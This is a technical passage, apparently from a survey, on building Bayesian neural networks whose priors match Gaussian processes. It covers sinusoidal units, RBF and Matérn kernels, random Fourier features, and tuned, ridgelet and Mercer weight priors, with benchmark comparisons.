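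Student-t weights give the Matérn kernels. For a single input, the Student-t density with 2ν degrees of freedom and scale 1/ℓ is exactly the spectral density of the Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and lengthscale ℓ. A unit with weight w completes one cycle every 2π/|w|, so large weights add rapid variation. Weight distributions with heavier tails therefore give rougher sampled functions.

| Distribution of the weight (scale 1/ℓ) | Kernel | Share of weights beyond ±3/ℓ |
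|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | RBF | 0.3% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 3% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 6% |
| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom (Cauchy) | Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 20% |

The Gaussian limit still holds when the incoming weights are Cauchy, even though they have infinite variance. A sine always lies between -1 and 1, so the hidden units' outputs have finite variance whatever the distribution of the incoming weights. Only the output weights need a finite variance.

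With several inputs, independent Student-t weights give a product of one-dimensional Matérn kernels, which is not isotropic. For example, with ten inputs and independent Cauchy weights, two points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.37 if they differ in a single coordinate, but only 0.04 if they differ equally in all ten. To get the isotropic Matérn kernel, one draws a Gaussian weight vector for each unit and divides the whole vector by √(c/(2ν)), where c is a single chi-squared random number with 2ν degrees of freedom, drawn separately for each unit. The RBF kernel is isotropic without this rescaling, because independent Gaussian weights already have the same distribution in every direction.

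Meronen and colleagues also derive kernels for two waves that can replace the sine: a triangle wave and a "periodic ReLU", which is the sum of two triangle waves a quarter of a period apart. Both are piecewise linear, so they are quick to compute. A triangle wave is a sine plus weaker sines at three, five and higher odd multiples of its frequency. The kernel is therefore a mixture of RBF kernels with length scales ℓ, ℓ/3, ℓ/5 and so on, which is exactly stationary. The first RBF kernel has 98.5% of the variance, so the prior is very nearly RBF.

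### Cosine units with Gaussian biases and Matérn activations

The uniform bias is essential to the derivation. Pearce, Tsuchida and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks*, examined cosine units with Gaussian biases, which one might expect to give a periodic prior. They don't, because every unit has a different random frequency. With bias variance σ_b² and weight standard deviation 1/ℓ, the kernel is proportional to

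exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2ℓ²) + exp(−2σ_b²) exp(−‖x + x'‖²/2ℓ²)

The printed formula has +2σ_b² where it should have −2σ_b². With σ_b = 1, it gives an average squared cosine of 4.2 at the origin, but a squared cosine can't exceed 1.

The first term is the RBF kernel. The second term fades for two neighbouring points as they move away from the origin, but stays constant for a point x and its mirror image −x. If σ_b is zero, every sampled function is symmetric about the origin, so an observation at x = 3 also determines the value at x = −3.

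The Matérn activations in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020) have a different drawback, which is that their kernel is only locally stationary. It is a Matérn kernel multiplied by an envelope whose squared width is 2σ_b² + ℓ². Gaussian units, which these activations become in the limit of infinite smoothness, have the same drawback.

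The table compares these priors for one input and ℓ = 1. The output weights give a variance of 1 far from the origin for the cosine units and at the origin for the Matérn units.

| Hidden units | Prior variance at x = 0 | Prior variance at x = 5 | Correlation between x = 3 and x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, uniform bias | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cosine, bias standard deviation 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
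| Cosine, bias standard deviation 1 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Cosine, bias standard deviation 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Matérn, bias standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.00 |
| Matérn, bias standard deviation 3 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

A Gaussian bias with standard deviation 2 is as good as a uniform one, because the phases wrap around the circle and are almost evenly spread. The common standard deviation of 1 leaves a small unwanted correlation between the function values at x and −x.

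The Matérn activations also have a practical problem. According to *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2024), their derivation assumes binary white noise weights, a prior that makes the posterior very hard to learn. In practice, users substitute Gaussian weights and get only an approximation to the Matérn prior.

Spreading the centres of Gaussian units evenly can also bring the covariance closer to RBF. *Towards Expressive Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coker, Pradier and Doshi-Velez, 2019) scatters the centres at a constant density over a bounded region and gets a covariance close to RBF well inside it.

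### Periodic kernels and products of kernels

A truly periodic prior needs a change to the input instead of the activation. Pearce and colleagues replace a single input x with the pair (cos 2πx/p, sin 2πx/p), which goes once around the unit circle in each period p. The squared distance between two such pairs is 4 sin²(π(x − x')/p), so an RBF kernel on the pairs is exactly the periodic kernel. They use Gaussian units for the RBF kernel. Every pair lies at distance 1 from the origin, so the envelope in their kernel is a constant factor. Sinusoidal units with Gaussian weights would work equally well.

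Networks can also reproduce products of kernels. If h_A and h_B are hidden units with independent incoming weights, a unit that outputs h_A(x)h_B(x) has the average

E[h_A(x)h_A(x')] E[h_B(x)h_B(x')]

Multiplying a sinusoidal unit on the raw input by one on the circular pair multiplies their kernels, which gives a prior for a cycle whose shape drifts. The multiplication has to happen inside the hidden layer. Multiplying the final outputs of two networks gives the right covariance, but the result is not a Gaussian process because a product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian.

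### Random Fourier features and the error at finite width

Machine-learning researchers used the link between kernels and random frequencies well before they applied it to Bayesian networks. To speed up kernel methods, Rahimi and Recht (2007, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*) draw H frequencies w from the spectral density, compute the cosine and sine of w · x for each, and fit a linear model to the resulting 2H features. This is a sinusoidal network whose incoming weights stay fixed at their random initial values. With Gaussian output weights, it is exactly a Gaussian process whose kernel is the average of cos(w · (x − x')) over the H frequencies.

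This average has a random error, which one can compute exactly for the RBF kernel. Let r be the distance between the two inputs and q = exp(−r²/ℓ²). Then the mean of cos² is (1 + q²)/2 and the square of the mean is q, so the variance of a single cosine is (1 + q²)/2 − q = (1 − q)²/2. With H frequencies and s = 1, the standard deviation of the kernel error is

(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)) / √(2H)

The error is zero at zero distance and largest for distant points. The RBF correlation between points ten length scales apart is practically zero, but a network with 100 frequencies gives them a spurious correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative. With 1,000 frequencies it is about 0.02. The error depends on the number of inputs only through the distance r.

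A single sine with a random phase per frequency, as in the derivation above, gives spurious correlations of about 1/√H between distant points. Sine-cosine pairs give the same error for the same number of hidden units, since each pair uses two. Pairs are more accurate at short distances, though, and they give every input the same prior variance, which single units do only on average.

For a fixed pair of points, Rahimi and Recht prove that the probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2 exp(−Hε²/2). By this bound, 738 frequencies are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% probability, although about 200 are enough for the RBF kernel according to the formula above. Keeping the error small for all pairs in a region at once takes more frequencies. The number they prove sufficient grows in proportion to the number of inputs d and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to 1/ε².

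### When the data outnumber the hidden units

One observation with a correlation of 0.07 removes only half a percent of the prior variance, but many observations together can remove nearly all of it. The model has only 2H output weights, and each observation fixes one combination of them. Once the observations have fixed every combination, they determine the function everywhere, including regions that contain no data, just as two points determine a straight line.

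The table shows how fast this happens. It gives the approximate posterior variance at an input many length scales from all the data, when the observations are also far from each other, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. A Gaussian process with the exact RBF kernel has a variance of 1.00 there however many observations it receives.

| Observations | 100 frequencies (200 weights) | 1,000 frequencies (2,000 weights) |
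|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.095 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |

With fewer observations than weights, the variance falls by a fraction close to the ratio of observations to weights. Once observations outnumber weights, it drops to well below the noise variance. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect variance starvation.

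The speed of the collapse depends on the number of effectively independent observations. A thousand noisy measurements within a few length scales of one another determine only a few combinations of weights, so the collapse is much slower. Data in many dimensions are usually spread out, so nearly every observation is effectively independent.

Too few features can also reduce accuracy. In Rahimi and Recht's 2007 tests, 5,000 random Fourier features gave an error of 11.6% on a forest-cover classification task with 522,000 examples, compared with 2.2% for an exact kernel method. The features took 71 minutes and the exact method took 44 hours. But on a census regression task with 18,000 examples, 500 features gave an error of 5%, compared with 9% for the exact method, and took 36 seconds instead of 13 minutes.

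Random features are fast because there are fewer of them than data points, but having so few also makes their predictions overconfident. Using ten times as many features as observations to keep the uncertainty accurate requires inverting a larger matrix than an exact Gaussian process does.

Inferring the frequencies along with the output weights can help preserve uncertainty away from the data, since posterior samples with different frequencies disagree there. Meronen and colleagues did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a two-class problem with two-dimensional inputs. A network with only 30 hidden units reverted to the prior away from the data, much like the corresponding Gaussian process. The benefit is limited, because enough data would determine the frequencies too.

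### A recipe

These results lead to a procedure for building a network with an RBF function prior.

1. Rescale the inputs and outputs, and choose the variance s² and the length scale ℓ.
2. Use hidden units √2 sin(w · x + b) with independent Gaussian incoming weights of standard deviation 1/ℓ and biases uniform between −π and π. For 784 inputs and ℓ = 9.7, the standard deviation is 0.10. For a Matérn kernel, use Student-t weights instead.
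3. Give the H output weights a variance of s²/H each. An output bias with variance σ_b² adds σ_b² to every covariance, so predictions far from the data then return to an average level learned from the data instead of the prior mean. Leave it out unless that is the intention.
4. Choose the width. If the incoming weights will stay fixed, ten units per effectively independent observation keep about 90% of the prior variance far from the data.
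5. Draw one set of incoming weights and biases, and compare (s²/H) F Fᵀ with the target kernel matrix, where F again holds the hidden units' outputs. Include some test inputs far outside the training range.

The check in step 5 must use a single draw of the incoming weights, because the kernel averaged over many draws equals the target at any width, even with one hidden unit. In a single draw, kernel entries for distant points should differ from the target by about s²/√H. Much larger errors point to a mistake, such as weights with the wrong scale.

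### Tests on trained networks

In 2021, Meronen and colleagues tested periodic units in larger networks, using them only in the last hidden layer. For the regression tests, ordinary layers reduced the input to 25 learned features, which fed into 2,000 periodic units. The prior was therefore stationary with respect to the learned features, not the raw inputs. The network is guaranteed to revert to the prior on an unfamiliar input only if the earlier layers map that input to unfamiliar features.

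They used a Laplace approximation for inference. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the NLPD over ten train-test splits on four regression datasets.

| Last hidden layer | Boston (506 points) | Concrete (1,030) | Airfoil (1,503) | Elevators (16,599) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 ± 0.32 | 0.78 ± 0.16 | 0.51 ± 0.53 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Gaussian units (locally stationary) | 0.52 ± 0.30 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 ± 0.15 | 0.41 ± 0.04 |
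| Sine, RBF prior | 0.42 ± 0.34 | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.14 ± 0.17 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Periodic ReLU, RBF prior | 0.39 ± 0.30 | 0.74 ± 0.14 | 0.05 ± 0.12 | 0.74 ± 0.73 |
| Sine, Matérn prior (ν = 3/2) | 0.43 ± 0.27 | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.07 ± 0.15 | 0.37 ± 0.03 |

The largest gain is on airfoil, from 0.51 with ReLU units to 0.05 with periodic ReLU units. But the ReLU result varied widely between splits, and its root mean squared error was also worse, at 0.41 ± 0.21 against 0.26 ± 0.03. This suggests that the ReLU network fitted some splits badly, so better uncertainty may not explain the whole gap. The locally stationary Gaussian units did almost as well as the periodic ones.

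On the elevators dataset, the same periodic ReLU network scored 0.74, worse than ReLU's 0.38, again with a large spread and a worse mean error. The sine version matched ReLU there, so the RBF prior is probably not the cause. On Boston and concrete, the differences are smaller than the spread. Meronen and colleagues attribute most of the spread to some splits being harder than others. If so, comparing the networks on each split would be more informative than comparing these averages.

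They also tested the models on four classification datasets, where all had nearly the same accuracy. On the one based on Connect Four positions, the sine network with an RBF prior had a worse NLPD than the ReLU network (0.61 ± 0.02 against 0.57 ± 0.01). In both sets of tests, the test points came from the same distribution as the training points, so the results give little information about performance on inputs far from the data.

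In one test, networks trained on upright MNIST digits classified digits rotated in steps of ten degrees. All the models were about equally accurate, but the ReLU network stayed overconfident, while networks with Gaussian or sinusoidal units lost confidence as the digits turned. The Gaussian and sinusoidal networks were still too confident, since their average confidence never fell below about 0.55, although accuracy dropped below 0.2.

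Meronen and colleagues repeated this test with a single trained setting of the weights instead of an average over the posterior, and the results were almost identical. The improvement therefore came from the activation function and its effect on training, not from Bayesian averaging. One likely reason is that sines and Gaussian bumps are bounded, so their outputs can't grow with the input as ReLU outputs do.

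The last test used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how well the variance of their predictions separated CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100 and SVHN. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives the detection score used in D'Angelo and Henning's test on digits.

| Last hidden layer | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
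|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.974 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian units | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Sine, RBF prior | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| Matérn activation (ν = 3/2) | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Sine, Matérn prior (ν = 3/2) | 0.965 | 0.981 |

All the stationary and locally stationary networks detected the house numbers in SVHN better than the ReLU network did. On CIFAR-100, the sine network with an RBF prior did worst. Meronen and colleagues argue that some CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 so closely that a good model may treat them as familiar. They expected SVHN to be easier to detect than CIFAR-100, and it was for every network except the ReLU network, which detected CIFAR-100 better. The scores have no error bars, so the 0.001 gap between sine and Gaussian units can't be taken as a real difference.

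This was also a poor test of the theory. The last hidden layer had 512 units for 50,000 training images, far from the wide limit in which the correspondence holds, and the earlier layers came from a trained network and stayed fixed.

### Why approximate inference is harder with periodic units

Meronen and colleagues found periodic units harder to train and, above all, harder to use with approximate inference. The Laplace approximation often estimated the uncertainty in the biases badly, as did SWAG, the method used in the CIFAR-10 test, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited in the final phase of training. They compensated with many more hidden units, and advise using about 100 times as many as the layer has input features. The 30-unit network worked because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximated its posterior much more closely.

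The units' biases are phases on a circle, and over the range of the data a change in phase can nearly offset a change in the incoming weights. The posterior can therefore have curved ridges and several separate peaks, which a single Gaussian can't describe. The sum sin(w · x) + cos(w · x) gives a stationary kernel without a bias, provided the distribution of w is symmetric. In the 2021 tests this version gave the best NLPD on Boston (0.35 ± 0.32) but one of the worst on elevators (0.56 ± 0.54). With SWAG, its optimisation diverged on one small classification dataset.

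### Later tests

In 2024, Sendera and colleagues trained the frequencies and amplitudes of periodic activations to match a target Gaussian process on inputs between −3 and 3. The match held when they shifted the inputs far outside that range, while a trained non-periodic activation drifted away from the target. The periodic activations did not improve ordinary test scores. On the Boston data, a network with 128 periodic units had a root mean squared error of 2.91 ± 0.83, against 2.86 ± 0.84 with the non-periodic activation.

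Diaz-Bone and colleagues provided the most direct recent evidence in September 2026, when they compared an RBF prior with a ReLU prior on eight regression datasets. Their model adds a fixed random function to a trainable network and trains the network to cancel that function at the training inputs. Repeating this with ten random functions gives ten predictions that agree at the training inputs and differ elsewhere. The spread of these predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. Each random function is a sum of 1,024 cosines with frequencies drawn from the Gaussian spectral density for the RBF prior, and a random ReLU network for the ReLU prior.

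To test the uncertainty, they removed the middle third of the data along one input. They then used the same detection score to measure how well the spread separated ordinary test points from badly predicted points in the gap.

| Model | Detecting badly predicted points in the gap | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random ReLU functions | 0.749 | 0.177 |
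| Random cosines, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Random cosines, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The RBF prior with ℓ = 0.25 detected these points best on six of the eight datasets, tied on one and did worse than the ordinary ensemble on one. This was the shortest length scale they tried, and they chose it by its detection score, which biases the result upward. With ℓ = 0.5, its average was still better than that of either alternative.

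In the right-hand column, the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty followed the size of its errors more closely than the uncertainty of either model with a random function did. An RBF prior made the model better at detecting a gap in the data, but not at ranking its predictions by error. A kernel that depends only on distance contains no information about where the function is hard to predict.

The length scale also mattered in their reinforcement-learning experiments, where an agent uses uncertainty to decide what to explore. Of the four length scales they tried, the shortest (1) worked best in a two-dimensional maze, and the longest (7.5) worked best for a simulated running robot with 17 inputs. They suggest that when there are many input dimensions, the network has more trouble cancelling a rapidly varying random function, so the agent stays uncertain about familiar states.

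## Fitting a weight prior to a chosen Gaussian process

Sinusoidal units give a network an RBF prior by construction, but they require a particular kind of hidden layer. Someone who wants to keep a tanh or convolutional network can instead adjust the weight prior until functions drawn from the network resemble draws from the chosen Gaussian process. This adjustment happens before inference and uses no observed outputs.

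### The tuning loop

Let ψ stand for the adjustable settings of the weight prior, such as one variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer. Tuning repeats five steps:

1. Choose a set of measurement points.
2. Draw functions from the target Gaussian process at those points.
3. Draw networks from the weight prior and evaluate them at the same points.
4. Estimate the distance between the two sets of function values.
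5. Change ψ by a small step that reduces the distance.

Step 5 requires the gradient of the distance with respect to ψ, but the weights are random. We can write each weight as σε, where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian. For fixed ε, the sampled function varies smoothly with σ, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient.

Because the loop uses only samples from the two priors, the target can be any distribution over functions that one can sample, including a Gaussian process with a random length scale.

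### Choosing the distance

Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud (2017), in *Mapping Gaussian Process Priors to Bayesian Neural Networks*, minimised the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over functions drawn from the network, of the log ratio between the network's density and the Gaussian process's density. It has two parts:

KL = −(entropy of the network's function values) − (their average log density under the Gaussian process)

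The second part is easy to estimate from samples. The entropy is hard because it requires the density of the network's function values, which involves integrating over all the weights. According to Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, the 2017 method in effect optimised only the second part and stopped early.

An example with a single measurement point shows why it had to stop early. Suppose the target variance there is 1 and the network's output is Gaussian with variance v.

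| Network variance v | KL divergence | KL without the entropy part | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

Without the entropy term, the best variance is zero, so a long optimisation would shrink every sampled function to the mean of the Gaussian process.

The Wasserstein distance in the last column, used by Tran and colleagues, is the smallest average distance that samples of one distribution must be moved to become samples of the other. They estimate it by training a small auxiliary network, the critic, to give high values to functions from the Gaussian process and low values to functions from the Bayesian network. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1. The distance is the largest gap the critic can achieve between its average values on the two sets of functions.

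On standard regression datasets, the Wasserstein method kept improving the match to the Gaussian process. Two KL methods, one that stops early and one that estimates the gradient of the entropy, improved the match for the first few iterations and then made it worse.

The critic adds a lot of computation to each update of ψ. By default, it trains for 200 steps per update, and each step uses 128 new functions from each prior. If the target's length scale is random, each function from the Gaussian process needs its own matrix factorisation, which takes about M³/3 operations for M measurement points. That is roughly 9 billion operations per update of ψ with 100 points, and 9 trillion with 1,000.

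### What a weight prior can and can't match

How close the match can get depends on how flexible the weight prior is. Tran and colleagues tried three kinds:

- A Gaussian prior with one weight variance and one bias variance per layer.
- A hierarchical prior, in which those variances are random and follow inverse gamma distributions.
- A normalising flow, which passes Gaussian weights through a sequence of invertible functions and so allows correlated, non-Gaussian weights. It needs more than eight settings per weight, so they used it only for fully connected networks.

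A wide network with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights has four variances to tune, and its activation function fixes the form of the kernel. With ReLU units, the prior variance grows quadratically, and tuning can suppress this growth only by making the incoming weights small relative to the biases, which makes the sampled functions nearly constant.

Sendera and colleagues measured the effect on a one-dimensional regression task with an RBF target. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between networks with one hidden layer and the Gaussian process. These distances are meaningful only relative to one another, because even two finite sets of draws from the same process are some distance apart.

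| Hidden units | Gaussian weights, 50 units | Gaussian weights, 1,024 units | Flow, 50 units | Flow, 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bumps | 7.27 | 6.96 | 5.48 | 6.00 |
| Tanh | 7.57 | 8.04 | 6.22 | 10.41 |
| ReLU | 13.67 | 12.45 | 9.53 | 12.29 |
| Swish (a smooth relative of the ReLU) | 13.18 | 12.61 | 13.67 | 13.71 |

The choice of hidden unit mattered more than the width. With Gaussian weights and 50 ReLU units, the root mean squared error on the regression task was 1.16, roughly the same as predicting zero everywhere, compared with 0.25 for Gaussian bumps. The flow came closer than Gaussian weights in most narrow networks but got worse with 1,024 units. Sendera and colleagues attribute the decline to the flow giving every weight its own distribution, which breaks the assumptions behind the Gaussian limit.

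Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024), in *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, examined the weights a network needs to match a Gaussian process well. They drew 100 functions from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and trained a separate network on each, starting from nearly the same weights so that the final weights were comparable. As the length scale fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and then 0.05, the average variance of the weights rose from 0.0018 to 0.0087 and then 0.067. At the shortest length scale, the variance differed between layers by a factor of nearly 14. The weights also had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

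One variance per layer captures differences between layers, but not correlations between weights. Ghorbanian and colleagues conclude that these correlations matter more than the non-Gaussian shape of the weight distribution. Their networks had 7,801 weights and biases, and 100 samples can reveal at most 99 independent directions of correlation, so their estimate of the correlations is necessarily coarse.

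### Results with tuned weight priors

The effect of tuning the prior is easy to see in a classifier. Tran and colleagues drew networks from the standard Gaussian prior for LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and found that each one assigned nearly all the MNIST digits to a single class. The problem didn't show in the average over many networks, which looked balanced. After they tuned the prior towards an RBF target with a variance of 1, individual networks spread their predictions much more evenly over the classes.

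They then sampled the posteriors of three networks on CIFAR-10 with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that uses small batches of data. The table gives each network's accuracy, then its NLPD.

| Weight prior | LeNet5 | PreResNet20 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 74.7%, 0.748 | 85.3%, 0.498 | 81.5%, 0.581 |
| Standard Gaussian, tempered posterior | 74.1%, 0.756 | 87.7%, 0.396 | 82.3%, 0.540 |
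| Tuned Gaussian | 75.2%, 0.736 | 86.9%, 0.429 | 83.3%, 0.518 |
| Fixed hierarchical | 75.2%, 0.721 | 87.3%, 0.409 | 86.0%, 0.435 |
| Tuned hierarchical | 76.5%, 0.695 | 88.2%, 0.381 | 87.0%, 0.413 |

Tuning either kind of prior raised accuracy on every network, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. But on the two larger networks, replacing the Gaussian prior with an untuned hierarchical one helped more than tuning the Gaussian prior did. On PreResNet20, tempering the standard prior also worked better than tuning it. So matching a Gaussian process explains only part of the improvement, and learning the scale of each layer's weights from the data probably explains much of the rest.

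The tuned priors also gave the best results on most of the regression datasets, beating an ensemble of five ordinary networks on both error and NLPD. In an active-learning test, where labels are added for the points with the most uncertain predictions, the final error on the protein dataset was 4.04 with the tuned Gaussian prior and 4.43 with the standard one. On the energy dataset the tuned prior was slightly worse, at 0.461 against 0.442.

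Cross-validation is the alternative to tuning the variances. For a network with one hidden layer and nine candidate values for each of its four variances, it required 6,561 training runs, which took more than a day on 512 processor cores. The best settings performed only slightly better than the tuned prior, which a four-core laptop could compute in a reasonable time. Tran and colleagues admit that no theory shows a Gaussian process to be the right target, and call the choice "essentially heuristic".

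### Learning the activation function too

The activation function limits how closely the network can match the chosen Gaussian process, so Sendera and colleagues tune it along with the weight variances. Their activation function is a small network with a single layer of five units.

They also replace the critic with a formula. The 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances, has a closed form for two Gaussians. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, its square is

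‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

At a single point with mean zero, this is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. They estimate the network's mean and covariance from 512 or 1,024 sampled functions and put them into the formula.

The formula uses only the mean and covariance, which don't depend on the width of a single hidden layer, so a network with five hidden units can have as low a distance as one with 5,000. A low distance is therefore evidence that the kernel is right, but it doesn't show that the network is wide enough.

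With one hidden layer of 128 units, the method was about as accurate as the deeper networks of Tran and colleagues, but its uncertainty estimates were not clearly better. Its root mean squared error was 0.496 against 0.504 on the protein data, and 4.91 against 4.46 on the concrete data, with a standard deviation of 0.75 for both. On the one-dimensional task, its error was lower (0.20 against about 0.25) but its NLPD was worse (0.30 against about 0.25).

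A tuned prior normally has to be tuned again whenever the length scale changes. Sendera and colleagues avoid this with a hypernetwork, a network that takes the length scale and returns the weight variances and the activation function. One can then choose the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, as for a Gaussian process. On a small test problem, this gave a length scale of 1.65 for the network and 1.84 for the exact Gaussian process with the same Matérn kernel.

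They also applied the method to a household electricity dataset with about two million rows. Fitting the prior took about an hour and approximate inference about two hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than three days for exact Gaussian process inference on one processor. The NLPD was −1.49, against −1.46 for a common approximate Gaussian process. It was −1.46 when the length scale was ten times too long and −1.485 when it was ten times too short, so the prior had little influence on test scores with this many observations.

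### Calculating the weight prior from the kernel

Two methods derive a distribution over the weights from the kernel directly, without tuning.

Matsubara, Oates and Briol introduced the ridgelet prior in 2021. A network with one hidden layer approximates an integral over all possible hidden units, and the ridgelet transform gives the output weight each unit needs to reproduce a particular function. These weights depend linearly on the function, so if the function is drawn from a Gaussian process, the weights are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance computable from the kernel.

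With this method, the network provably converges to the desired Gaussian process. Alberts and Bilionis point out two drawbacks. Evaluating the density of the weights requires inverting a covariance matrix for each layer, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the width, so a layer ten times as wide takes a thousand times as many steps. The error bound also has a term of order D^(−1/d), where D is the number of points used to approximate the transform and d is the number of inputs. Halving this term takes twice as many points with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten.

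Alberts and Bilionis propose the Mercer prior as a cheaper alternative. Mercer's theorem writes a kernel as a sum over fixed patterns φₙ, called eigenfunctions, each with a variance λₙ. Their prior gives a network function f(x; w) the density

p(w) ∝ exp( −½ Σₙ ⟨f, φₙ⟩² / λₙ )

where ⟨f, φₙ⟩ is the integral of f times φₙ and measures how much of the pattern the function contains. A weight setting gets a low density if its function contains a lot of a pattern that the Gaussian process rarely produces. The formula mimics the density of an ordinary Gaussian vector, with the eigenfunctions taking the place of the inverse covariance matrix.

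Evaluating the sum exactly would be slow, so the method samples a few eigenfunctions and input points at every step and feeds the resulting noisy gradient to a sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each of the two factors of ⟨f, φₙ⟩ needs its own random input points, because squaring a single noisy estimate gives a value that is too large on average. The computation per step grows only linearly with the number of weights, but the sampler may need thousands of steps to produce one independent draw.

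The paper's main test used Brownian motion, whose kernel is min(x, x') and whose eigenfunctions are sines. With 20 eigenfunctions, which account for about 99% of the variance, the sampled networks followed the overall trend but were too smooth. With 1,000 eigenfunctions and a hidden layer of 1,000 units, a statistical test could not distinguish the networks' values from Brownian motion at most inputs, though it could near zero. The paper gives the largest error in the covariance as under 5% but also as 0.43, which would be 43% of the true value of 1 at that point.

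A more basic difficulty is that a density over weights does not carry over unchanged to functions. If a model has one weight w and output f = w³, and f should be standard Gaussian, the Mercer recipe gives w a density proportional to exp(−w⁶/2). The density of f is then proportional to |f|^(−2/3) exp(−f²/2), which has a spike at zero. Networks with many weights may suffer less from this, but Alberts and Bilionis have no proof that their prior converges to the Gaussian process.

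The method also fails for the RBF kernel. The kernel's eigenfunctions are known only for Gaussian inputs, and the computation became unstable after roughly 100 eigenfunctions, too few for a good approximation. The prior works for kernels with convenient eigenfunctions, such as sines, and for custom kernels that the user specifies one eigenfunction at a time.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Network required | Closeness to the target | Cost of the prior | Inference afterwards |
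|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Gaussian or hierarchical weights | Any, but a close match can take several layers | Limited by the activation function | Repeated sampling, about 100 points at a time | Any method |
| Normalising-flow weights | Small and fully connected | Closest in narrow networks, worse in wide ones | Over eight settings per weight | Needs a more complex density |
| Tuned weights and activation | One wide hidden layer | Close in the range of the measurement points | About an hour for the largest dataset | Any method |
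| Ridgelet prior | Narrow layers and few inputs | Proven to converge | Cubic in the width | Matrix inversions at every step |
| Mercer prior | One wide hidden layer worked best | Close for Brownian motion, poor for RBF | Linear in the number of weights | A sampler that accepts noisy gradients |

For an RBF target, the practical choices are the tuned priors. Tuning Gaussian weights produces a list of variances, which Sendera and colleagues used with both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. Alberts and Bilionis's objection that such methods restrict the user to one inference algorithm therefore does not apply to tuned Gaussian weights. Inference is more awkward with the Mercer prior because its normalising constant depends on the length scale and is intractable, which makes it difficult to learn the length scale together with the weights.

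### Between and beyond the measurement points

Every tuning method compares the two priors only at the measurement points, so it leaves the prior uncontrolled elsewhere.

The distance gives little warning of a mismatch away from the measurement points. Suppose the target has an RBF kernel with s² = 1 and ℓ = 1, and the measurement points lie between −3 and 3. A very wide network of Gaussian bumps, with centres of standard deviation 10 and a bump width of 0.71, has exactly the right length scale. If its variance is 1 at the origin, it is 0.96 at x = 3, so the error at the measurement points is at most 4%. An estimate of the variance from 512 sampled functions has a standard error of about 6%, so a single step of the tuning loop can hardly detect the mismatch. But the network's prior variance falls to 0.61 at x = 10 and 0.01 at x = 30, while the target's variance is still 1.

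One remedy is to spread the measurement points more widely. For the regression datasets, Tran and colleagues took 70% of their 100 points from the training inputs and 30% at random from the whole input domain. This controls the prior in gaps between training inputs, but not outside the domain. Extending the range in the example to ±30 would raise the standard deviation of the centres to about 100. The network would then need about ten times as many hidden units with one input, and about 10¹⁰ times as many with ten inputs.

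Wider point sets are even less useful for images, because randomly generated pixels do not resemble the unfamiliar images a classifier will be given. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used 32 training images per step and no other points. Their tuned priors still helped in one test on unfamiliar inputs, where networks trained on MNIST digits were less confident about images of other characters than they were with the fixed priors. The tuning does not guarantee this, however.

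The other remedy is a periodic activation, which makes the prior stationary, so a match in one region holds everywhere. Sendera and colleagues use a sum of sines and cosines with ten trainable frequencies. If the biases are spread widely enough, each frequency contributes an RBF kernel with its own length scale, and the network's kernel is a weighted sum of these ten kernels. This suits an RBF target perfectly, but a Matérn target is harder to match because the sum is always infinitely smooth and can only imitate roughness down to its shortest length scale.

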